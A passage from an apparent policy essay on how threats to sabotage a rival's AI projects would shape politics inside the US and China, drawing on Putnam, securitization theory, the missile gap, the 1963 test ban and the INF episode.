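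Officials also have careers to protect. In *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) surveyed nearly 500 American foreign policy and national security professionals and found that their views on China varied widely. But about a quarter described cases of professional pressure, and many saw a degree of "groupthink" or "hawkflation" in Washington. In a secret meeting about Chinese sabotage, an adviser who privately favoured a deal might not say so.

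## Do foreign threats strengthen hardliners in the threatened state?

A threat can also change who attends that meeting and whose advice counts there. Hardliners, the officials and factions who oppose compromise with a foreign rival, have often spent years warning that the rival is dangerous. If the rival then threatens to disable the country's data centres, those warnings look justified and may make colleagues who recommended talks look naive. A leader who still wanted a deal might find few people in the government willing to help.

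### How a threat moves power inside a government

Suppose China's foreign ministry wants talks with Washington about AI, its security ministry opposes them, and its economic officials haven't decided. An American official then says publicly that the United States will sabotage any Chinese project that gets too far. The security ministry had predicted something like this, so the economic officials start to trust its other predictions. Anyone who still argues for talks risks looking like an American agent.

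The threatened state's leadership may treat AI as a matter of national survival, which justifies exceptional measures and takes the subject out of ordinary politics. Political scientists call this securitization. The security ministry gets money to protect AI laboratories and the authority to decide who may know about them. If the foreign ministry later wants to offer inspections, it will need the security ministry's permission, and it may not know what there is to inspect.

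Something similar happened in the Soviet Union in the late 1920s. *The Gorbachev Revolution* (Snyder, 1988) describes how Stalin used a 1927 war scare against rivals in the Communist Party, whom propaganda portrayed as in league with foreign imperialists. Young militants exaggerated the danger of foreign subversion to remove older officials who were blocking their promotion. The police and the arms industry gained power, and Snyder argues that such institutions kept exaggerating foreign threats to protect their own interests long after the emergency had passed.

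But there was barely an emergency in 1927. While Stalin loudly warned of the danger in public, the foreign minister told the Politburo that talk of imminent war was "utter nonsense". Hardliners who can invent a threat don't need a foreign government to make one, so a rival that refrains from making threats won't necessarily weaken them. A real threat probably helps them most with colleagues who wouldn't have believed an invented one.

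### Deals that both capitals can approve

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a game played at two tables. Leaders bargain with foreign governments at one table, and at the other with the legislators, agencies and interest groups whose support they need at home. Putnam defines a government's "win-set" as all the agreements that those domestic groups would approve. A deal is possible only if the two governments' win-sets overlap. The approval need not be democratic or involve a vote. Japan's armed forces, for example, had a special say over whether Japan ratified the London Naval Treaty of 1930.

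A threat can enlarge the target's win-set by making the absence of a deal worse, but it can also shrink the win-set by giving the decision to people who dislike deals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the US and China disagree over how many surprise inspections China would allow each year, and that the US Senate insists on at least 6.

| Who decides in Beijing | Most inspections it would accept without a threat | Most it would accept under a threat |
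| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign ministry | 10 | 12 |
| Security ministry | 4 | 7 |

Without a threat, the foreign ministry decides, and the two sides could agree on any number from 6 to 10. If it still decides after the threat, the range widens to between 6 and 12. But if the threat puts the security ministry in charge, they could agree only on 6 or 7, even though both ministries have become more willing to compromise. If the senators then reacted to a Chinese counterthreat by insisting on 8, no deal would be possible.

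A small win-set can also help in bargaining, since a negotiator can truthfully say that nobody at home would accept more. Before the threat, the United States might have got 10 inspections, but with the security ministry in charge it can get 7 at most. Putnam notes that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship usually have trouble making this claim believable, but an American threat could make it easier for China's diplomats.

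A leader may also promise something in good faith and then fail to get it approved at home, which Putnam calls "involuntary defection". Foreign governments can find this hard to distinguish from cheating. If sabotage is the penalty for cheating, they could attack a government that had meant to comply.

Foreign pressure sometimes helps the people who want a deal. Before the 1978 Bonn summit, the United States pressed West Germany to stimulate its economy. Some German officials privately agreed but couldn't overcome opposition from the finance ministry, the central bank and business. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt, who also privately favoured the policy, "let himself be pushed" into it. Putnam judges that the foreign pressure was necessary but would have failed without German supporters. The pressure came from allies, and Putnam expects pressure from an adversary to be more likely to cause a backlash.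 Past cases may understate the risk of backlash, because governments tend to avoid public pressure when they expect it to backfire.

Gottfried and Trager (2024), in *A Preference for War*, found signs of such a backlash in a survey experiment on presidential approval. When a foreign leader used aggressive rhetoric, respondents approved less of a president who compromised and more of one who went to war. In certain conflicts, respondents also preferred an equal division of whatever was in dispute, and would take risks to avoid a smaller share. An AI agreement that preserved one country's lead would be hard to present as an equal division.

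In principle, a government could avoid the backlash by aiming its threats carefully. Putnam advises states to direct trade retaliation at groups in the other country that are still undecided, since it is wasted on firm supporters and firm opponents. This requires a good understanding of the other country's politics, but even the friendly governments at Bonn were usually wrong about one another's domestic politics. Putnam also quotes two scholars of international crises who found that governments seldom tried to assess their opponents' internal politics and did "pretty miserably" when they tried.

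### When outside pressure helps reformers

In a 1988 report, Snyder proposed that moderate foreign pressure helps reformers by making reform seem necessary, while intense pressure hurts them by making a more militarized kind of reform seem appropriate. This was advice on how to treat Gorbachev's reforms. Snyder (1989), in *International Leverage on Soviet Domestic Change*, argued that the West could help reform in the Soviet Union, contrary to the common view. Patman, in *Reagan, Gorbachev and the emergence of 'New Political Thinking'*, traces Gorbachev's reforms partly to the changed international environment of Reagan's first term.

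The timing of foreign pressure matters in this argument, as well as its strength. According to Snyder, the West's vigorous response to the invasion of South Korea in 1950 discredited the Soviet hard line and so helped officials who wanted a less assertive foreign policy. Some of these officials, including the premier, Georgy Malenkov, came to power after Stalin's death. The United States still refused to compromise, which then hurt them, and Malenkov's career foundered partly because Washington responded so unhelpfully to his new ideas on strategy.

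One weakness of the rule is that pressure is easy to label "moderate" or "intense" once the result is known. Snyder did name some examples of intense pressure in advance, including the deployment of Reagan's planned missile defences. That example is awkward for both sides of the AI debate, because if a system that might weaken the Soviet deterrent counted as intense pressure, an American dash for superintelligence should too, with or without a threat of sabotage. Snyder also acknowledges as an anomaly that Soviet domestic controls relaxed during the Second World War, when the foreign threat was extreme.

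The Korean example suggests that pressure helps reformers when it punishes something the hardliners did. If hardliners had pushed China into a race for superintelligence and sabotage then ruined the project, their rivals could blame them. But if China is not racing, their rivals have no failed policy to blame them for, and the hardliners can say that the United States attacked a country that had shown restraint.

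### Japan under embargo, 1940–41

Japan's army already had most of its power before the American embargo, which is a familiar example of pressure that strengthened militarists. From 1936 only serving officers could be army or navy minister, so either service could bring down a cabinet by withdrawing its minister. The war in China, which escalated in 1937, gave the armed forces most of the central government's budget.

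In July 1940 the Japanese army used its veto to remove the prime minister, Yonai Mitsumasa, an admiral who had resisted an alliance with Germany. Konoe Fumimaro replaced him, with General Tojo Hideki as army minister. A few days after the new cabinet took office, President Roosevelt restricted exports of aviation fuel and high-grade scrap metal. Japanese leaders had known for a year that such restrictions might come, because the United States had given notice in 1939 that it would end the two countries' commercial treaty. But Germany's defeat of France that June probably strengthened the expansionists more than the threat of restrictions did, since it left French and Dutch colonies in Asia exposed.

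Events in Japan in 1941 fit the hardliner argument better. In mid-July Konoe re-formed the cabinet to remove the foreign minister, Matsuoka Yosuke, who had obstructed talks with Washington. The new cabinet still went ahead with occupying southern Indochina. The United States, which had been supplying roughly four-fifths of Japan's oil, froze Japan's assets on 26 July, and the freeze soon became an oil embargo. Konoe proposed a meeting with Roosevelt, but Washington wanted agreement on the main issues first. Tojo refused to withdraw the army from China, and when Konoe resigned in October, Tojo replaced him as prime minister.

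To show that the embargo caused the change, historians would need evidence that people who had been undecided or opposed to war came to support it because of the embargo. Notes of meetings between the cabinet and the military chiefs provide some. The head of the naval staff, Nagano Osami, argued that Japan was using up its oil and would be weaker the longer it waited. Naval leaders had been warier than the army of fighting the United States, and the embargo gave them a reason to fight soon or not at all. The army's refusal to leave China was much older than the embargo, so the embargo doesn't explain it.

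The pressure also led Japan to propose in November that it would pull its troops out of southern Indochina if it could buy oil again. The United States wanted them out of China too, and the army would not have let any Japanese cabinet agree to that. In Putnam's terms, the embargo may have enlarged Japan's win-set slightly, but not enough to include what Washington wanted. The embargo did much more to hasten the war than to put the militarists in power.

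### Iran after the "axis of evil" speech

On 29 January 2002 President George W. Bush called Iran, Iraq and North Korea an "axis of evil". Iran's president, Mohammad Khatami, was a reformer who had won two landslide elections, and his allies controlled parliament. Weeks earlier, Iranian diplomats had worked with Americans at a conference in Bonn to set up a new government in Afghanistan. The speech made it easy for Iranian hardliners to say that cooperation had gained Iran nothing.

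Iran's reformers had lost most of their political power by 2005. Conservatives won Tehran's city council in 2003, when few people voted, and parliament in 2004, after the Guardian Council had barred more than 2,000 candidates. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad won the presidency in 2005, and the Revolutionary Guards then gained large government contracts.

The hardliners already had a veto before the speech, though. The Guardian Council, a body of clerics and jurists, could reject candidates and laws. The courts had closed more than a dozen reformist newspapers in the spring of 2000, and that August the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, stopped parliament from relaxing the press law. The low turnout in 2003 suggests that many voters were disappointed by how little Khatami had been able to change at home.

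No public records show that the speech made Khamenei or the council less tolerant of reformers. Such records would be much better evidence than the order of events. The known facts support, at most, the claim that the speech embarrassed those who had favoured cooperation and gave an argument to hardliners, who were already winning.

A threatened government may still make concessions while its reformers are losing power to hardliners. In October 2003, a few months after American forces overthrew Saddam Hussein in neighboring Iraq, Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend uranium enrichment. Iran's chief negotiator, Hassan Rouhani, was an insider whom Khamenei trusted. The suspension lasted only until 2006.

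### Can hardliners sell a deal that moderates can't?

Many scholars think a hawk, a leader who favours confrontation, is better placed to make peace than a dove, who favours cooperation. The standard example is Richard Nixon, a fierce anti-communist who went to China in 1972. Voters know less about foreign affairs than leaders do, so they assume a hawk who proposes a deal must have a good reason, but they can't tell whether a dove would have proposed it even if it were unwise.

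Schultz (2005), in *The Politics of Risking Peace*, analyses the problem with a formal model in which two mutually distrustful states have two periods to learn whether they can cooperate. Neither knows at the start what the other wants. Schultz also points out that a leader from a hawkish party moves towards the political centre by pursuing diplomacy, which may appeal to the typical voter. The model gives a reason why a hawk might do better but does not measure the advantage.

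Mattes and Weeks (2018) surveyed 1,200 Americans in April and May 2017 about a fictional President Richards, in office in 2027 at a time of great tension with China over the Arctic. They randomly described him as a hawk or a dove, and as having either left policy unchanged or withdrawn troops and cancelled military exercises. The peace gesture raised disapproval by 35 percentage points if Richards was a dove but only 12 if he was a hawk.

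The respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the gesture, both kinds of president lost approval, but the dove lost more. If China responded with friendship, the hawk gained approval, while the dove still lost some. Respondents were more confident that the gesture was in the national interest when a hawk made it, and more likely to see a hawk who made it as a moderate.

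This is a serious objection to the idea that stronger hardliners always make agreement less likely. But Richards was not responding to a Chinese threat, so respondents had little reason to think he was giving in. The experiment also did not test whether a hawk would want to make the gesture. A threat that brings hawks to power may produce a government that could win public support for a deal but does not want to make one.

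Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that the balance between these effects depends on elections. An elected leader has to convince voters, so a hawk's credibility is valuable. An unelected leader needs it much less. Such a leader may depend on a powerful elite, but its members tend to know enough about foreign affairs to judge a deal for themselves, so a dove's eagerness to negotiate matters more. Goldfien's cases are Reagan with Gorbachev, and Menachem Begin of Israel with Anwar Sadat of Egypt in the 1970s. In both, an elected hawk made peace with an unelected dove, and each leader found the other's type a convenient partner.

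If Goldfien is right, an American threat that strengthened Chinese hardliners would make Beijing less willing to negotiate and gain little in return. A Chinese threat that strengthened American hawks might do less damage, because an American hawk could win approval for a deal more easily than a dove could. But both of Goldfien's cases succeeded, so they can't show how often unelected doves try and fail. Mao, who received Nixon in 1972, is also hard to call a dove.

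Moderates can partly offset their disadvantage. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, argue that a dovish American president can bargain with other political elites. Jimmy Carter, for instance, offered public works projects to wavering senators to get the Panama Canal Treaty approved. Foreign rivals may also help. According to *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation*, they have a reason to concede more to a dove who faces a hawkish opposition, because the dove's successor would probably be harder to deal with. A government that understood this would hesitate to threaten a rival whose moderates were close to losing power.

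### Who would have to approve an AI deal?

In an estimate for IAPS of whether sabotage threats would work, Delaney treats each country as a single decision-maker. Delaney considers this somewhat accurate for China and less so for the United States. Putnam would object even for China, because top officials nearly always disagree about what the national interest requires.

The makeup of China's delegation offers some evidence about which institutions in Beijing shape its position on AI. At the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the foreign ministry led the Chinese side, which included officials from science, industry and planning bodies and the internet regulator. Their attendance doesn't show which of them wanted limits. Even the foreign ministry may have been carrying out orders rather than arguing for a policy. Two months later, it announced that China had suspended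 nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

Sceptics about today's language models may be a more important group to watch. Delaney observes that more influential people in China than in the United States doubt that these models will lead to superintelligence. These sceptics have little reason to support a race. An American threat could undermine them, because their colleagues would ask why Washington would risk a war over something that wasn't going to work.

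In the United States, a formal treaty would need 67 Senate votes, and private companies make many of the decisions it would restrict. Some official advice favours racing, such as the congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project for AI. Delaney warns that China hawks could win the argument even if negotiation were in the American interest, because yielding to sabotage might look weak. Delaney also expects the government to take more control of AI if China began sabotaging American projects. That would give security agencies more influence, but it might make a deal easier to carry out, because the government could then bind companies that would otherwise be free to ignore the deal.

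Outsiders can't see much of this debate. Cerny and Truex surveyed American foreign policy professionals about the pressure to sound tough, but nobody has comparable evidence from China's top leadership or its security agencies. Public reactions, such as the nationalist commentator Hu Xijin's response to American talk of strikes, reveal little about what ministries advise in private. Outsiders may notice if a security agency takes over a delegation or starts to control what AI researchers publish. But they will still have trouble telling whether a threat caused the change, because China's leaders have been giving security more weight for years for reasons unrelated to AI.

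## Who gains from keeping the threat alive?

A threat of sabotage can also change politics inside the state that makes it. If the United States threatened Chinese AI projects, its agencies would need money to prepare the attacks, and companies would win contracts to help them. Both could lose that money if Washington and Beijing later agreed to limits. Hendrycks and Khoja want the standoff to last only until states can move to an arrangement they can verify, but by then many jobs might depend on the standoff.

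### Making AI a matter of survival

Securitization theory comes mainly from *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, a 1998 book by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that they kept the traditional idea that security is about survival but asked how people come to see something as a threat to survival. For example, a leader might declare that a rival's AI could end the nation's independence. If the audience agrees, the leader can take steps that ordinary politics would rule out, such as attacking another country's companies in peacetime.

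Buzan and colleagues held that "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such". *'Securitization' revisited*, a 2016 review of the theory, criticises them for leaving it unclear who the audience is and how anyone can tell that it has accepted the issue as a threat. In Paul Roe's study of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the review describes, Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public but still won Parliament's formal approval. A president planning covert sabotage would need an even smaller audience, perhaps a few congressional committees and the heads of the agencies involved.

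The theory applies whether or not the danger is real and the leader is sincere, so it doesn't explain why some people keep raising the alarm. One explanation is bureaucratic self-interest. *Alarums and Excursions*, a chapter from the Cato Institute, a libertarian American think tank, argues that security agencies exaggerate threats to protect support for their missions, and look for new enemies when old ones fade.

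In *Myths of Empire*, Snyder blames coalitions for the self-defeating expansion of Germany, Japan and other great powers. Groups with separate interests in colonies, weapons or economic self-sufficiency backed one another's projects and justified them all as necessary for national survival. They often came to believe this, and in several countries that belief helped drive them from power. An American coalition on AI could form in the same way. A cyber agency wants money for sabotage, chipmakers want subsidies, and AI companies want fewer rules. If each supports the others' requests as ways to beat China, the resulting policy may be more hostile than any of them intended.

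The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A president could compensate an agency that was protecting its budget, but would have to bargain with several groups at once to break up a coalition. If the members sincerely believed China was about to dominate the world, compensation would not be enough.

Snyder found that such coalitions often had "faith in threats", seeing the enemy as implacable but likely to give way under pressure. German naval planners before the First World War thought Britain would strangle their trade, yet did not expect serious British resistance while Germany's navy caught up. An American who believed that China would exploit any pause in AI development, but would quickly give in to threats of sabotage, would be making a similar bet.

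### From a declared threat to a permanent mission

Agencies may prepare for sabotage without any declared threat. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that cyber command needs little reason to develop attacks on AI data centres, because preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is its job even when little is at stake. Such preparations are therefore weak evidence that anyone has found a real danger.

A declared threat would give preparations for sabotage a public purpose and probably a bigger budget. Secret access to a data centre rarely lasts because the owners update software and replace equipment, so an agency would need money every year to find new ways in. It would recruit specialists and promote those who did the work well. According to the Cato Institute chapter, the people who perform an agency's most essential task tend to rise to the top, and the agency teaches newcomers why the task matters.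 Ending the mission would then threaten careers, including those of some of the president's advisers.

Other people would come to depend on the mission too. According to the same chapter, members of Congress typically join defence committees because of a local base or factory, and rarely question the threats that justify one another's projects. Weapons companies mostly leave public warnings to officers, politicians and the experts they fund. Think-tank analysts who hope for government jobs tend to write about how to counter a threat, which offends few people, rather than whether the threat is serious.

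Secrecy would make the agencies' claims hard to challenge. Almost no one outside the agencies would know what was happening inside a Chinese data centre, and the mission would cost each taxpayer too little to give them a reason to find out.

Suppose China then offered to admit inspectors if the United States stopped hacking its data centres. The president would ask the hackers whether they could catch China cheating. They could sink the deal without lying, by describing every way China might cheat and leaving out how likely each was. They would have less reason to object to a deal that still needed them. Under MIRI's draft treaty, for instance, each side would run its own verification and could still sabotage a state that tried to build superintelligence.

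Self-interest also affects which dangers get attention. Agencies prefer threats that suit the skills they already have, and a cyber command can do a lot about a Chinese data centre but very little about an American laboratory that loses control of its own AI. By the Cato chapter's reasoning, governments tend to respond weakly when precautions would burden a few groups heavily and benefit everyone slightly. Strict safety rules for AI companies fit that description well. An American government could therefore prepare thoroughly to stop a Chinese superintelligence while neglecting the risk of an accident at home.

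### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, and many Americans feared that it would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. The State Department's Office of the Historian has published the main official forecast, a *National Intelligence Estimate* from early 1960. It predicted that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961, but the Soviet Union had deployed four. The head of Air Force intelligence had expected a number near the top of the predicted range, and considerably better missiles than most of the other agencies did.

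| Forecast | Date it referred to | Soviet ICBMs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Head of Air Force intelligence | Mid-1960 | 50 |
| National Intelligence Estimate, early 1960 | Mid-1960 | 35 |
| National Intelligence Estimate, early 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 |
| Joseph Alsop, newspaper columnist | 1963 | Up to 1,500 |
| Revised official estimate, September 1961 | Autumn 1961 | 10–25 |

The 50 comes from Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, and Alsop's figure from Military Wiki.

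Several people found the estimates useful. John F. Kennedy took up the "missile gap" in August 1958, while preparing to run for re-election to the Senate, and used it again in his 1960 presidential campaign. Alsop told newspaper readers that the United States would have only 130 missiles in 1963 against the Soviet Union's 1,500. The Air Force wanted more missiles and bombers. When U-2 spy planes found no additional Soviet missiles, the Air Force general Curtis LeMay argued that the missiles must be in areas the planes had not photographed.

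Some evidence against the missile gap was available early. According to another estimate in the Office of the Historian's collection, Soviet missile tests were proceeding in an orderly way, not as a "crash" programme. In April 1960 a group of intelligence analysts reported that the Soviet Union had only one operational ICBM site. The government responded by setting up a permanent group to search all possible locations. Day's *Of myths and missiles* recounts that the first successful spy satellite flew that August, but definitive proof came only from a mission in late 1961. The official estimate fell to between 10 and 25 in September 1961, which was still too high, as Weapons and Warfare points out.

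Self-interest explains only part of the episode. According to a 1968 talking paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. The CIA had its own reputation to defend, but Soviet behaviour supports this claim. Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missiles he did not have, and Soviet officials worked hard to keep Americans from counting Soviet missiles. Rivalry between the American services also helped correct the error, since Army and Navy intelligence generally gave lower figures than the Air Force.

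American missile programmes continued after the gap had disappeared. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no gap, yet the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force and had more ICBMs than the United States by about 1970. The warnings had predicted a Soviet lead about a decade too early, and the American build-up may have helped to bring it about.

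Satellites could settle the argument over missiles because launchers are visible from above. An "AI gap" might last much longer, because no satellite can show whether the AI inside a data centre has begun to design its successor.

### Technology firms and the "AI race"

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that the largely American story of a Chinese race to superintelligence could come true if people act on it. In April 2026, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim published *When the Chips Are Down*, on technology companies as power brokers in the US-China "AI race". One of the four presented much of its argument in a Transformer article, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. According to this argument, the companies have used fear of China to ask for military contracts, lighter regulation and, in some cases, export controls.

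Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. When California considered a bill in 2024 that would have required safety tests for powerful AI models, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In August 2025 the same firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry.

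The firms made similar arguments in 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes their submissions. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that US state laws could weaken national security. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic supported the aim of strengthening American dominance and asked the government to remove regulatory barriers to the rapid use of AI. Abiri argues that talk of national survival leaves lawmakers with only one patriotic choice. Buzan and colleagues described much the same process.

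Two of the three people who proposed MAIM had also promoted the AI race. Eric Schmidt chaired a government commission that in 2021 called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI. Alexandr Wang's company, Scale AI, won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and in January 2025 Wang told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War". *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed MAIM, came out two months later. It warns every state, including the United States, that rivals will sabotage a bid for dominance, so its argument is not simply good for business.

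The money is easier to document than its influence. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. But AI also improved greatly in those years, so the Pentagon might have bought more of it even without lobbying. Self-interest is also not confined to those who promote the race. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic and has also funded research organizations whose work shaped the Biden administration's chip controls.

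Rendall and colleagues compare the lobbying to cases in Snyder's work in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats. The companies know more than almost anyone else about how close superintelligence might be, but they have much less inside knowledge of China's intentions. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that American companies are mainly racing one another and use the possibility of Chinese AGI as a justification.

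Most of this lobbying is for freedom and money to develop AI faster, and none of it is for threats of sabotage. It could still make a negotiated limit harder to reach, because a company can't easily support a pause after spending years telling Congress that any delay would hand the future to China.

The Pentagon has adopted similar language. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI Acceleration Strategy on 9 January 2026. According to the strategy, speed wins and moving too slowly is now riskier than moving imperfectly. But the budget did not match the strategy, and Washington was cutting some of the agencies and funds that would have carried it out. Fear of a rival does not automatically bring more money, even to the agencies best placed to use it.

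The Pentagon and the AI companies also don't always want the same things, which makes their coalition less solid than the ones Snyder described. Anthropic won a $200 million contract in July 2025 but refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

### Who gains in China?

China has comparable interests, though outsiders know far less about them. Abiri sees a similar but not identical pattern in Beijing, where leaders also describe AI as a contest between great powers. In July 2023 the government dropped a plan to make companies get a licence before offering any generative AI service, but kept security assessments and strict content rules. Some scholars think it did so to give Chinese firms an advantage. Abiri concedes that the evidence is circumstantial, because outsiders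 can't see the internal debates.

Chinese chipmakers have the clearest commercial reason to prefer tension. By May 2026 the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but The Cipher Brief reported that no chips had arrived, because Beijing had been quietly steering buyers towards domestic suppliers. Those suppliers would face much stiffer competition if relations improved and Nvidia could sell freely. This does not show that they lobbied for the policy, since a government that feared another American embargo would want its own chip industry anyway.

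Security agencies may gain too. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. The instruction may be sensible, since foreign agencies would like to learn what these people know. But it also gives security officials more say over who meets foreign researchers, and informal talks about AI safety depend on such meetings.

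American declarations can help these Chinese interests. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one person's remark, but it suggests how interests in rival countries can support each other without any contact.

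### Companies that profit from calm

Other powerful firms want less hostility. Nvidia calls export controls "misguided", and an association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has opposed stronger ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined President Trump's delegation to Beijing in May 2026. The administration has repeatedly loosened the controls, although many in Washington want a harder line. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes the anger of national security experts when the administration let Nvidia resume sales of a weaker chip, the H20. These sales would be hard to explain if firms and agencies with an interest in confrontation controlled American policy.

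Nvidia has reason to oppose a policy of threatening Chinese data centres, whose operators are potential customers. It also has reason to oppose limits on AI, because a treaty would close some of those data centres and a cap on computing power would cut its sales in both the United States and China.

The owners of American data centres might oppose sabotage threats more firmly, because China could retaliate by sabotaging those centres. Taxpayers would share the cost of preparing sabotage, but retaliation would fall on a few large companies with many lobbyists. The Cato Institute chapter predicts a more balanced debate when a policy's costs and benefits are both concentrated. The companies might instead demand that the government protect their sites, which would give security agencies another mission.

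Self-interest makes a warning less informative, but it doesn't show that the warning is false. Suppose officials think there is a 20 percent chance that China has a secret project to automate AI research. An agency with nothing at stake might report such a project 90 percent of the time if it existed and 10 percent of the time if it didn't, so its report should raise the officials' estimate to 69 percent. An agency whose budget depended on finding such projects might be just as likely to report a real one, but might also report one 60 percent of the time when there was none. Its report should raise the estimate only to 27 percent, which would give the officials reason to investigate further but not to start sabotaging data centres.

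### What the Joint Chiefs got for the test ban

Agencies will sometimes accept an agreement that threatens their work if they get enough in return. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the American armed services, had long resisted a ban on nuclear tests. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The Chiefs told the Senate they could support the treaty if the government promised four "safeguards": to carry out an extensive programme of underground tests, keep its weapons laboratories modern, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests quickly, and improve its ability to detect Soviet tests.

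Kennedy confirmed these promises in a letter to Senate leaders that September, and the Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19 later that month. The Chiefs' support probably mattered a great deal, since many senators would have hesitated to overrule a united military. LeMay, by then one of the Chiefs as head of the Air Force, went along, but he told senators he would probably have opposed the treaty if the United States had not already signed it.

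The safeguards were expensive. In the three decades after the treaty, the United States conducted about twice as many nuclear tests as it had before. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the development of new weapons. Governments did not conclude a ban on all tests until 1996. President Clinton offered another set of safeguards to win support for the ban, including a costly programme to maintain warheads without testing them, but the Senate still rejected the ban in 1999.

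An AI agreement might need bargains of this kind. A cyber agency could accept a ban on fully automated AI research in return for more money to monitor China, which would also help with verification. A promise to stay ready to resume the banned work would be much more dangerous. If the United States had suddenly resumed atmospheric testing, the Soviet Union would have had years to respond before the results changed the balance of power. A standby data centre with the right software already installed might cut the warning time to months or even weeks. China would have to plan for that, and would probably want its own standby data centre.

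## Did military pressure produce earlier arms agreements?

Agencies may want to keep a threat available, but governments have sometimes given one up in exchange for an agreement. People who think pressure produces agreements usually cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the 1972 treaty on missile defence, and Libya's surrender of its weapons programmes in 2003. In both Cold War cases, the United States threatened to deploy its own weapons. Only Libya faced threats to destroy what it was building, so it is the best guide of the three to how a government might react to threats against its AI projects.

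### Missiles in Europe, 1979–84

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile nuclear missile that could reach all of Western Europe. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* cites a Soviet official who said that a few defence chiefs made the decision without expert advice, and that the missile factories pushed hard for it.

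NATO responded in December 1979 by threatening to station 572 American missiles in Western Europe from late 1983 and offering that the United States would meanwhile negotiate limits on both sides' missiles. Moscow worried most about the 108 Pershing IIs. *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021) reports that NATO's experts thought a Pershing II would take 15 to 20 minutes to hit a Soviet target. The Soviet side spoke of 5 to 8 minutes, because its sensors would need about 10 minutes to confirm the launch.

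In November 1981 President Reagan proposed the "zero option". The United States would cancel its deployment if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s and two older types of missile. Moscow refused to destroy missiles it already had in return for the United States cancelling missiles that had not yet arrived. Some of the Americans who drafted the offer had apparently expected a refusal. NATO carried out its threat in November 1983, when the first American missiles reached Europe. The Soviet delegation then walked out, which suspended the talks that the threat was meant to help.

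That autumn was already tense. In September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and a Soviet early-warning system had falsely reported an American missile launch. In November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. An American intelligence review concluded in 1990 that Soviet leaders might really have feared an attack. Historians still disagree about this, and Simon Miles, who has used archives from the former Eastern bloc, argues that Soviet leaders never believed the exercise was cover for a real attack.

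In November 1983, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets seemed so afraid of an attack that someone ought to tell them nobody was planning one. In January 1984 he gave a softer speech about the interests that ordinary Americans and Russians shared. Beth Fischer once described this period as a "Reagan reversal" but has since qualified the argument. In a chapter of Gassert and colleagues' book, Fischer argues that Reagan had always wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and saw the military build-up as a way to force the Soviet Union to negotiate.

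The softer tone didn't bring a quick result either. The Soviet Union agreed to new talks in January 1985, while Konstantin Chernenko was still its leader, and pressure and reassurance may both have contributed to that. But the Soviet position on the missiles hardly changed until after Mikhail Gorbachev took over in March.

### How Gorbachev came to accept zero

The best evidence that the Pershings worked is Gorbachev's private description of them as "a gun pressed to our temple", made while he was preparing for his October 1986 summit with Reagan in Reykjavik. At the summit he largely accepted the zero option for Europe and agreed to leave British and French nuclear weapons out of the deal. But he tied these concessions to limits on Reagan's planned missile defences, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and Reagan rejected those limits.

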